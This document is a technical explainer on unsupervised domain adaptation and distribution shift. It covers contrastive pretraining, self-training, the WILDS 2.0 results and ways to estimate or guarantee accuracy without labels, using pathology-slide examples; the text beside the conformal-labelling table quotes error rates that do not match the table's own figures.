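FixMatch beat the better of the two matching methods by 8.7 points. Cai and colleagues expected SwAV to place subclasses of the same class close together, which would give the features some expansion, but they did not measure this. Unlike the learner in their theorem, FixMatch uses pseudo-labels on the target and, in this version, adjusts the predicted class proportions, so the gain may not come from consistency alone.

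The gains were smaller when source and target differed mainly in style, as artistic images and photographs do. Adding FixMatch to MDD raised average target accuracy from 89.2% to 89.8% on the Office-31 benchmark and from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home. FixMatch also did worse than ordinary training on Camelyon17, so its success on new subclasses is not a reason to expect it to succeed on data from new hospitals.

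### How contrastive pretraining connects domains

SwAV is a form of contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same input and dissimilar features for different inputs. A classifier then learns the classes from source labels. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studies when such a classifier also works on the target. In its simplest example, the source contains labelled sketches of a clock and a butterfly, and the target unlabelled photographs of both.

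With only four images, any feature is a combination of a constant and three patterns:

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The class and mixed patterns are identical on sketches, so the source labels fit both equally well. The patterns are opposites on photographs, so a classifier that relied on the mixed pattern would get both photographs wrong.

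Which patterns the network learns depends on how often alterations make two images look alike. Removing colour can make a clock photo resemble a clock sketch, and cropping it tightly can make it resemble a butterfly photo. The class pattern is stronger than the mixed one if images that differ only in style are easier to confuse than images that differ in both style and class. The style pattern is stronger than the mixed one if images that differ only in class are easier to confuse than images that differ in both. When both conditions hold, the mixed pattern is the weakest, and a network with capacity for only the stronger patterns does not learn it. The features can still distinguish sketches from photographs, so the two domains do not need to have similar features.

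Shen and colleagues estimated these quantities by training classifiers to tell apart altered images from two groups, such as clock photos and butterfly sketches, and took more errors to mean a stronger connection. Across 12 source–target pairs from DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, ratios of the estimates explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy. Target accuracy was 4 to 16% lower when the researchers chose unlabelled images with worse connections than when they used random subsets of the same size. Like the film-review test, these estimates require labels, because someone has to sort the target images by class.

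In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) estimated the same quantities for two adaptation tasks with natural shifts, from some hospitals to others in Camelyon17 and from some wildlife cameras to others in iWildCam.

| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Connection, different site only | 0.160 | 0.116 |
| Connection, different class only | 0.198 | 0.071 |
| Connection, both different | 0.152 | 0.076 |
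| Target score without pretraining | 65.2% accuracy | 30.4 macro F1 |
| Target score with pretraining | 91.4% accuracy | 31.2 macro F1 |

Camelyon17 meets both conditions and iWildCam narrowly fails one, which fits the large gain on Camelyon17 and the tiny gain on iWildCam. But this is weak evidence, because the deciding differences are only 0.008 and 0.005 and there are only two data sets. The gain on Camelyon17 also looks large partly because the comparison network was trained without altered images. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training with randomly altered images reached 82.0%.

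Qu and Xie's remedy is to fine-tune the pretrained network on source images altered to imitate the shift. For Camelyon17 they varied the stain colours, and for iWildCam they pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras where the same species had appeared. This improved on the best previous results by 1.1 percentage points on Camelyon17 and 0.9 on iWildCam. The alterations rely on knowledge of how hospitals and cameras differ, and each new kind of shift requires similar knowledge.

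### Adding self-training

*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) combines SwAV with FixMatch in eight adaptation tasks. It trains every network from scratch and chooses settings using only held-out source data, which is more realistic than tuning on target labels. The table gives target accuracy for three of the tasks and the average over all eight.

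| Method | Living-17, new subclasses | FMoW, satellite images | CIFAR-10 → CINIC | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 60.3% | 56.5% | 74.3% | 48.9% |
| Self-training | 71.3% | 56.8% | 78.2% | 57.0% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 74.1% | 61.8% | 77.5% | 62.4% |
| Both | 82.2% | 65.3% | 79.9% | 67.6% |

Combining self-training with contrastive pretraining beat the better single method on every task, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. When the labelled, unlabelled and test data all came from the same distribution, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised the average only from 79.3% to 80.1%, so the extra benefit seems specific to shifted data. It also depended on including target images in the pretraining. With only source images, the combination did about as well as contrastive pretraining alone on both source and target images.

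Garg and colleagues assume that class proportions are the same in source and target, and that each input's most likely label does not change. Label shift violates the first assumption, so the averages are evidence for combining the methods only when the class proportions are known to be stable.

They explain the extra benefit with a simple model. Each input has one weak cue that predicts the label in both source and target, and 20 spurious measurements that match the label perfectly in the source but are random in the target. A classifier trained on the source relies mainly on the spurious measurements, and by their formula it labels only 52% of the target correctly. Self-training from this classifier reinforces the wrong measurements and leaves accuracy near 50%. Contrastive pretraining strengthens the weak cue enough for most pseudo-labels to be right, and self-training can then remove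 most of the remaining dependence on the spurious measurements. The theorem by Cai and colleagues assumes that the learner finds the best solution, so it doesn't account for the effect of the starting point.

Garg and colleagues also froze the trained networks and fitted new final layers. When fitted on target labels, the new layer was about 14 points more accurate on contrastive features than on features learned without contrastive pretraining, so pretraining had made the classes easier to separate. Self-training changed the accuracy of this layer little, but it made a layer fitted on source labels more accurate on the target. In these tests, then, contrastive pretraining mainly separated the clusters, and self-training mainly helped the source labels carry over to them. The transfer was still imperfect, since the layer fitted on source labels remained less accurate on the target than the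 one fitted on target labels.

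## What confidence and unlabelled data show about reliability on shifted inputs

The researchers in these experiments had labels for the target data, so they could measure how well their methods worked. A hospital that adapts a classifier to its own unlabelled slides usually has only the classifier's outputs, and must use those to decide whether to trust the predictions.

### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and consistency

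A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. For example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Consistency is the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. Unlabelled data are enough to measure confidence and consistency, but measuring accuracy or calibration requires labels.

In the two-cluster example, suppose the model is 99% confident about any reading at least 0.5 from the boundary, and both source clusters then move right by 2.

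| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 99% | 99% |
| Predictions that survive a change of up to 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 1 point | 49 points |

The model misclassifies about half of the target inputs, but its confidence and consistency, the two measures available without labels, are as high as before. Rescaling its confidence to match its accuracy on held-out source data would not help, because the two already match there almost perfectly.

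Good calibration does not guarantee useful predictions either. If 10% of a hospital's patches contain tumour, a model that labels every patch normal with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but finds no tumours.

Confidence and consistency are harder to interpret after semi-supervised training, because high values partly reflect that the training optimized for them. For example, the Camelyon network that came to label every patch from one hospital as normal was perfectly consistent on those patches.

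### Validating on pseudo-labels

*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of consistent mistakes. The researchers asked Qwen3-Omni, a language model that can process audio, which of two computer-generated pieces of music was better. Two runs of the model agreed on musical quality for 94.4% of 500 pairs, but its choices matched the human labels only 60.4% of the time. When human annotators judged the same pairs again, they matched the original labels 75.2% of the time.

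Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni to pseudo-label about 110,000 pairs, keeping only those where its choice stayed the same after they swapped the order of the two pieces. They then trained a much smaller reward model, which predicts people's preferences, on these pseudo-labels. They monitored training with cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice.

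The reward model's loss on held-out pseudo-labelled pairs stayed stable, while its loss on human-labelled pairs rose substantially and could exceed 1.2. Giving both pieces a 50% chance every time would result in a loss of 0.693. Accuracy on the human-labelled pairs changed much less, and was about 71% before any training on human labels. A model that is right 71% of the time has a loss of about 0.60 if it is 71% confident in each choice, and 1.2 if it is about 98% confident. The reward model had therefore become far too confident, and validation on pseudo-labels did not reveal this.

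Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to a distribution shift between the pseudo-labelled and human-labelled data. The shift includes the labels, since a model and a person can choose different pieces from the same pair. Qwen3-Omni produced both the training and held-out pseudo-labels, so a reward model that copied its mistakes would score well on the held-out ones.

Their remedy was label smoothing, which replaces training targets of 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1. After further training on human labels, the smoothed model predicted preferences for musical quality with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 75.2% without smoothing and 75.0% without any pseudo-labels. They also shortened the pseudo-label stage for the smoothed model, so smoothing may not explain all of the improvement.

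### Eight natural shifts

WILDS 2.0, the benchmark update from Sagawa and colleagues, remains an unusually broad test of whether unlabelled data help under natural shifts. It added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight data sets, making each 3 to 13 times larger. The researchers compared ordinary training on the labelled data with three families of methods: feature matching (CORAL and DANN), self-training (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student) and pretraining on unlabelled data (SwAV for images and masked language modelling for text).

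Six of the data sets had unlabelled data from the target, which makes them adaptation settings. For iWildCam, the unlabelled photographs came from cameras in neither the labelled nor the test set. For CivilComments, the unlabelled data were additional online comments, and the test measured accuracy on demographic groups that the labelled data already included. The table shows results on the target, and higher numbers are better.

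| Data set and task | Measure | Ordinary training | Best method with unlabelled data | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours | Accuracy | 82.0% | 91.4% (SwAV) | 67.7% |
| FMoW, land use | Accuracy, worst region | 34.8% | 37.8% (Noisy Student) | 32.1% |
| iWildCam, animal species | Macro F1 | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 27.9 |
| PovertyMap, household wealth | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | 0.30 |
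| GlobalWheat, finding wheat heads | Accuracy, averaged over sites | 50.5% | 49.3% (Noisy Student) | 42.7% |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | 19.7 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Accuracy, worst group | 66.6% | 66.9% (Pseudo-Label) | 65.7% |
| Amazon, star ratings | Accuracy, 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2% | 53.9% (masked language modelling) | 52.3% |

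Unlabelled data clearly helped only on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On both datasets, Noisy Student and SwAV beat ordinary training, while the other four methods did worse than it. The 0.3-point gain on CivilComments is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Only Noisy Student helped, which is surprising because it and FixMatch both combine pseudo-labels with altered images. Unlike FixMatch, Noisy Student first trains a teacher fully on the labelled data and then updates the pseudo-labels only occasionally. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constant updating may do harm, though they did not test this difference separately.

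Altering the training images was at least as important as the unlabelled data. On Camelyon17, it raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 11.2 points, and SwAV added a further 9.4. The alterations included random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals. Comparable alterations are less well developed for text and molecules. Altering an image can also change the right answer. For example, cropping a photograph of a field can remove a wheat head that the model is supposed to find, so the researchers did not use the alterations for GlobalWheat. On PovertyMap, the alterations made no difference.

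Some data sets had true labels for the "unlabelled" examples, which made it possible to measure how much those examples would help if labelled. On FMoW, training on them with their labels raised worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 58.7%. Noisy Student, which used the same images without those labels, gained 3 points, about an eighth as much. On iWildCam, training with the labels raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0, but no method improved the score using the images alone.

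Accuracy on the source was a poor guide to accuracy on the target. On held-out Camelyon17 patches from the source hospitals, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both scored 91.3%, slightly above the 90.6% for ordinary training. At the target hospital, both did more than 10 points worse than ordinary training, so choosing by source accuracy would have meant picking a worse method. Repeated runs of ordinary training also varied more on the target, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points compared with 1.2 on the source.

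Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method on labelled data from outside both the source and the target, such as data from another hospital. A team with only source labels would have less to guide its tuning, so it could get worse results.

Newer methods also help on some of these shifts. In 2026, an equal-weighting method from Nielen and colleagues helped on Camelyon, but they used different networks and hospital splits, so their results are not directly comparable with SwAV's. They also tested only image classification, so their results do not show whether unlabelled data can now help with molecules or reviews.

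### Inputs unlike any training data

In an unseen shift, even the unlabelled training data do not resemble the data the model is used on. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this with CIFAR-100 in *Generalized Semi-Supervised Learning via Self-Supervised Feature Adaptation*. They trained on 400 labelled clean images and further unlabelled images, then tested on five kinds of corruption that were absent from training.

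When the labelled and unlabelled images were all clean, FixMatch correctly classified about 26% of images with unseen corruptions, compared with 7% for a network trained on the labelled images alone. Unlabelled source data can therefore improve accuracy on a distribution they do not come from, presumably because better features for clean images are also somewhat better for corrupted ones. But 26% is still low, and no one could have detected this from the clean images.

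Liang and colleagues then corrupted some or all of the unlabelled images in ten other ways, so that the labelled, unlabelled and unseen test data all differed. SSFA in the table is their method, here added to FixMatch.

| Unlabelled images | Test images | Labels only | FixMatch | FixMatch with SSFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half corrupted | Clean | 10.6% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| Half corrupted | Same ten corruptions | 8.9% | 4.7% | 23.2% |
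| Half corrupted | Five unseen corruptions | 6.9% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| All corrupted | Clean | 10.6% | 15.7% | 25.7% |
| All corrupted | Same ten corruptions | 8.9% | 3.5% | 22.2% |
| All corrupted | Five unseen corruptions | 6.9% | 8.5% | 22.5% |

FixMatch did worse on the ten corruptions it had trained on than on the five it had not. Wrong pseudo-labels are a likely reason, since FixMatch trained on them for images with the first ten corruptions but not for images with the other five. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, but on the first ten FixMatch did worse than even the network that used no unlabelled images.

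SSFA is designed to improve the pseudo-labels before the model learns from them. Besides the classes, the network learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated, a task that needs no labels. Before pseudo-labelling a batch, SSFA adjusts the features by one step to improve rotation recognition on that batch. It labels the images with the adjusted features, then discards the adjustment. Liang and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that the step also improves classification if both tasks would change the features in sufficiently similar directions, but checking that condition on unlabelled images requires their true classes.

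A change of image style reduced accuracy more than corruption did. In one test on the Office-31 benchmark, the labelled images were product photographs from Amazon, the unlabelled images came from a webcam, and the unseen test images came from a digital SLR camera. Training on the labelled images alone gave 61.0% accuracy on the SLR photographs. Using FixMatch to train on the webcam images as well reduced this to 19.3%, and adding SSFA raised it to 62.5%. Training on unlabelled data from one new source can therefore make a model much less accurate on another.

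### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the model's average confidence on target inputs, which is right if the model is calibrated there. Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, is a more careful version from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg and colleagues, 2022). It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out source data.
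2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those source examples fall below.
3. Predict that target accuracy equals the share of unlabelled target examples above the threshold.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of the patches from hospital A and has confidence below 70% on 10% of the patches, though not necessarily the same ones. ATC then sets its threshold at 70%, because the share of patches below it equals the error rate. If 25% of patches from hospital B fall below the threshold, ATC predicts 75% accuracy there. This prediction assumes that the share below the threshold also equals the error rate at hospital B.

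In the two-cluster example, the source error is zero and every target reading is at least as far from the boundary as the source readings were. ATC therefore predicts 100% accuracy after the shift of 2, but the true accuracy is 50%.

No adjustment to the method can remove this risk in general. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shift, finding a classifier's target accuracy is as hard as finding the correct target labelling. If a tool could work out any classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data, its user could change a classifier's predictions in one small region and learn the usual label there from whether the estimated accuracy rose or fell. Repeating this for every region would recover all the labels, which the two-world argument rules out. Every method of estimating accuracy therefore has to rely on some assumption about how the source and target are related.

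The earlier example of crowded cells shows how much the assumption matters. The same unlabelled patches at hospital B could include about 12% tumours under covariate shift or 40% under label shift. The best classifier for hospital A, which labels every patch normal, would be right 88% of the time under covariate shift and 60% under label shift. If it was calibrated at A, its average confidence at B would be 88% either way, which is 28 points too high under label shift.

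Methods designed for one kind of shift can still be useful when outside knowledge gives good reason to expect it. For example, *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) estimates properties of an unlabelled population, assuming label shift.

### Guarantees for automatic labels

Instead of estimating accuracy on every input, a method can accept only the labels most likely to be right and leave the rest to people. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, introduce a method of this kind called Conformal Labeling. The user chooses a limit, such as 5%, on the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted. The method then runs as follows:

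1. People label a random calibration sample, which shows some of the model's mistakes.
2. Each new example gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of those known mistakes about which the model was more confident. A low p-value means that the model is more confident about this example than about nearly all its known mistakes.
3. The method accepts every label whose p-value is below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off as high as possible while keeping the estimated share of wrong labels within the limit.

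Suppose the model is wrong on 267 of 1,000 calibration images, which suggests about 2,670 mistakes among 10,000 new ones. About 9% of those mistakes, or 240, should pass a cut-off of 0.09. If 5,000 labels pass in total, their estimated error rate is 4.8%, just within a 5% limit.

The guarantee holds on average over many random samples, so one run can exceed the limit. In a test on multiple-choice questions with a 10% limit and 1,000 calibration examples, 48% of runs exceeded it, but in nine runs out of ten the error rate was no more than about 11.4%. With only ten calibration examples, the 11.4% figure rose to 21.4%.

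The guarantee also requires the calibration examples and the new examples to come from the same distribution. Huang and colleagues tested it without this condition by calibrating on ordinary ImageNet photographs and labelling photographs with altered brightness. The table gives results for a 5% limit. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Brightness change | Model's accuracy | Error among accepted labels | Correct labels accepted | Images given a label |
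|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 5.0% | 72.3% | 56% |
| Level 1 | 69.0% | 5.9% | 65.1% | 48% |
| Level 3 | 64.2% | 5.9% | 61.5% | 42% |
| Level 5 | 52.8% | 5.6% | 53.9% | 30% |

The error rate among accepted labels stayed between 11.7% and 11.8% at every level of the shift, above the 10% limit. The shift mainly reduced the number of labels issued, which fell by almost half at the highest level.

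Huang and colleagues describe the method as empirically robust to moderate shift, but this test covers only one network and one kind of corruption. The model seems to have become less confident as it made more mistakes, so the method accepted fewer labels. If a new stain made tumours look like typical normal tissue, the model would instead make confident mistakes with low p-values, which the method would accept. Huang and colleagues recommend drawing the calibration sample from the same data that need labels, which avoids the shift but requires some target labels.

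### What a labelled target sample can show

A random sample of labelled target examples measures accuracy without any assumption about the shift. If a model is right on a share p of n independent examples, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labelled examples has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and an estimate from 400 has a margin of about 4. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, but the size of the unlabelled archive hardly affects it. Fewer labels are enough to catch a severe failure. For example, a model with 99% average confidence but 50% accuracy has only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of ten random examples right.

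The examples have to be independent, but patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so the model tends to get them right or wrong together. If 400 patches come from only four slides, and correctness has a correlation of 0.1 between patches on the same slide, they give about as much information as 37 independent patches. The margin is then about 13 points instead of 4. Taking a few patches from each of many slides avoids most of this loss.

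Unlabelled data can make such a sample slightly more informative. Prediction-powered inference takes a model's average prediction over many unlabelled examples and corrects it by the average mistake on the labelled ones. To estimate accuracy this way, one can use the model's confidence as the prediction of whether it is right. With 100 labels and a correlation of 0.5 between confidence and being right, the best version of this correction reduces the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to about 7. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that, under covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled data, one has to decide which population the estimate should describe and correct for the difference. For example, combining labels from hospital A with unlabelled slides from hospital B does not automatically give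 the accuracy at B.

High overall accuracy can hide failure on a rare group. Suppose one kind of tumour makes up 2% of patches and the model misses all of them. This lowers overall accuracy by only 2 points, which is less than the margin of error with 400 examples. A random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of these tumours. If the hospital can identify the group, it could label 100 examples from it to measure the model's accuracy on that group.

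*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for models that return a set of possible labels instead of one. The set covers an example if it includes the true label. At a hospital where 5% of patches are tumour, always returning "normal" covers 95% of patches but no tumours. Always returning both labels covers every patch but doesn't help distinguish tumour from normal tissue. Han and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shift, source labels and unlimited unlabelled target inputs are not generally enough to produce sets that are reliable for every class and no larger than necessary. In their experiments on action recognition and images, sets with good average coverage sometimes failed severely on particular classes.

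They therefore use labelled target examples from each class to decide how readily the model should include that class in its sets. Suppose the sets must cover at least 90% of every class, with 95% confidence that all classes meet this standard. Their formula then requires at least 42 labelled examples per class if there are two classes and 79 if there are 100. With fewer, the method has to include the class in every set. If tumours make up 1% of patches, finding 42 tumour patches by random sampling would mean labelling about 4,200 patches. More precise sets need more labels, because halving the permitted error in a class's cut-off takes roughly four times as many.

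Even a large, well-chosen sample taken in March is weak evidence of accuracy on a scanner installed in June, so the hospital has to keep sampling. If it labels 100 patches a month and accuracy is around 80%, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 11 points, and a smaller fall could be chance. Unlabelled data can help the hospital decide when to collect more labels, since a sudden change in average confidence or in the share of patches classified as tumour shows that the inputs have changed. If both stay stable, accuracy may still have fallen, because a concept shift, such as a new definition of tumour, would change neither.
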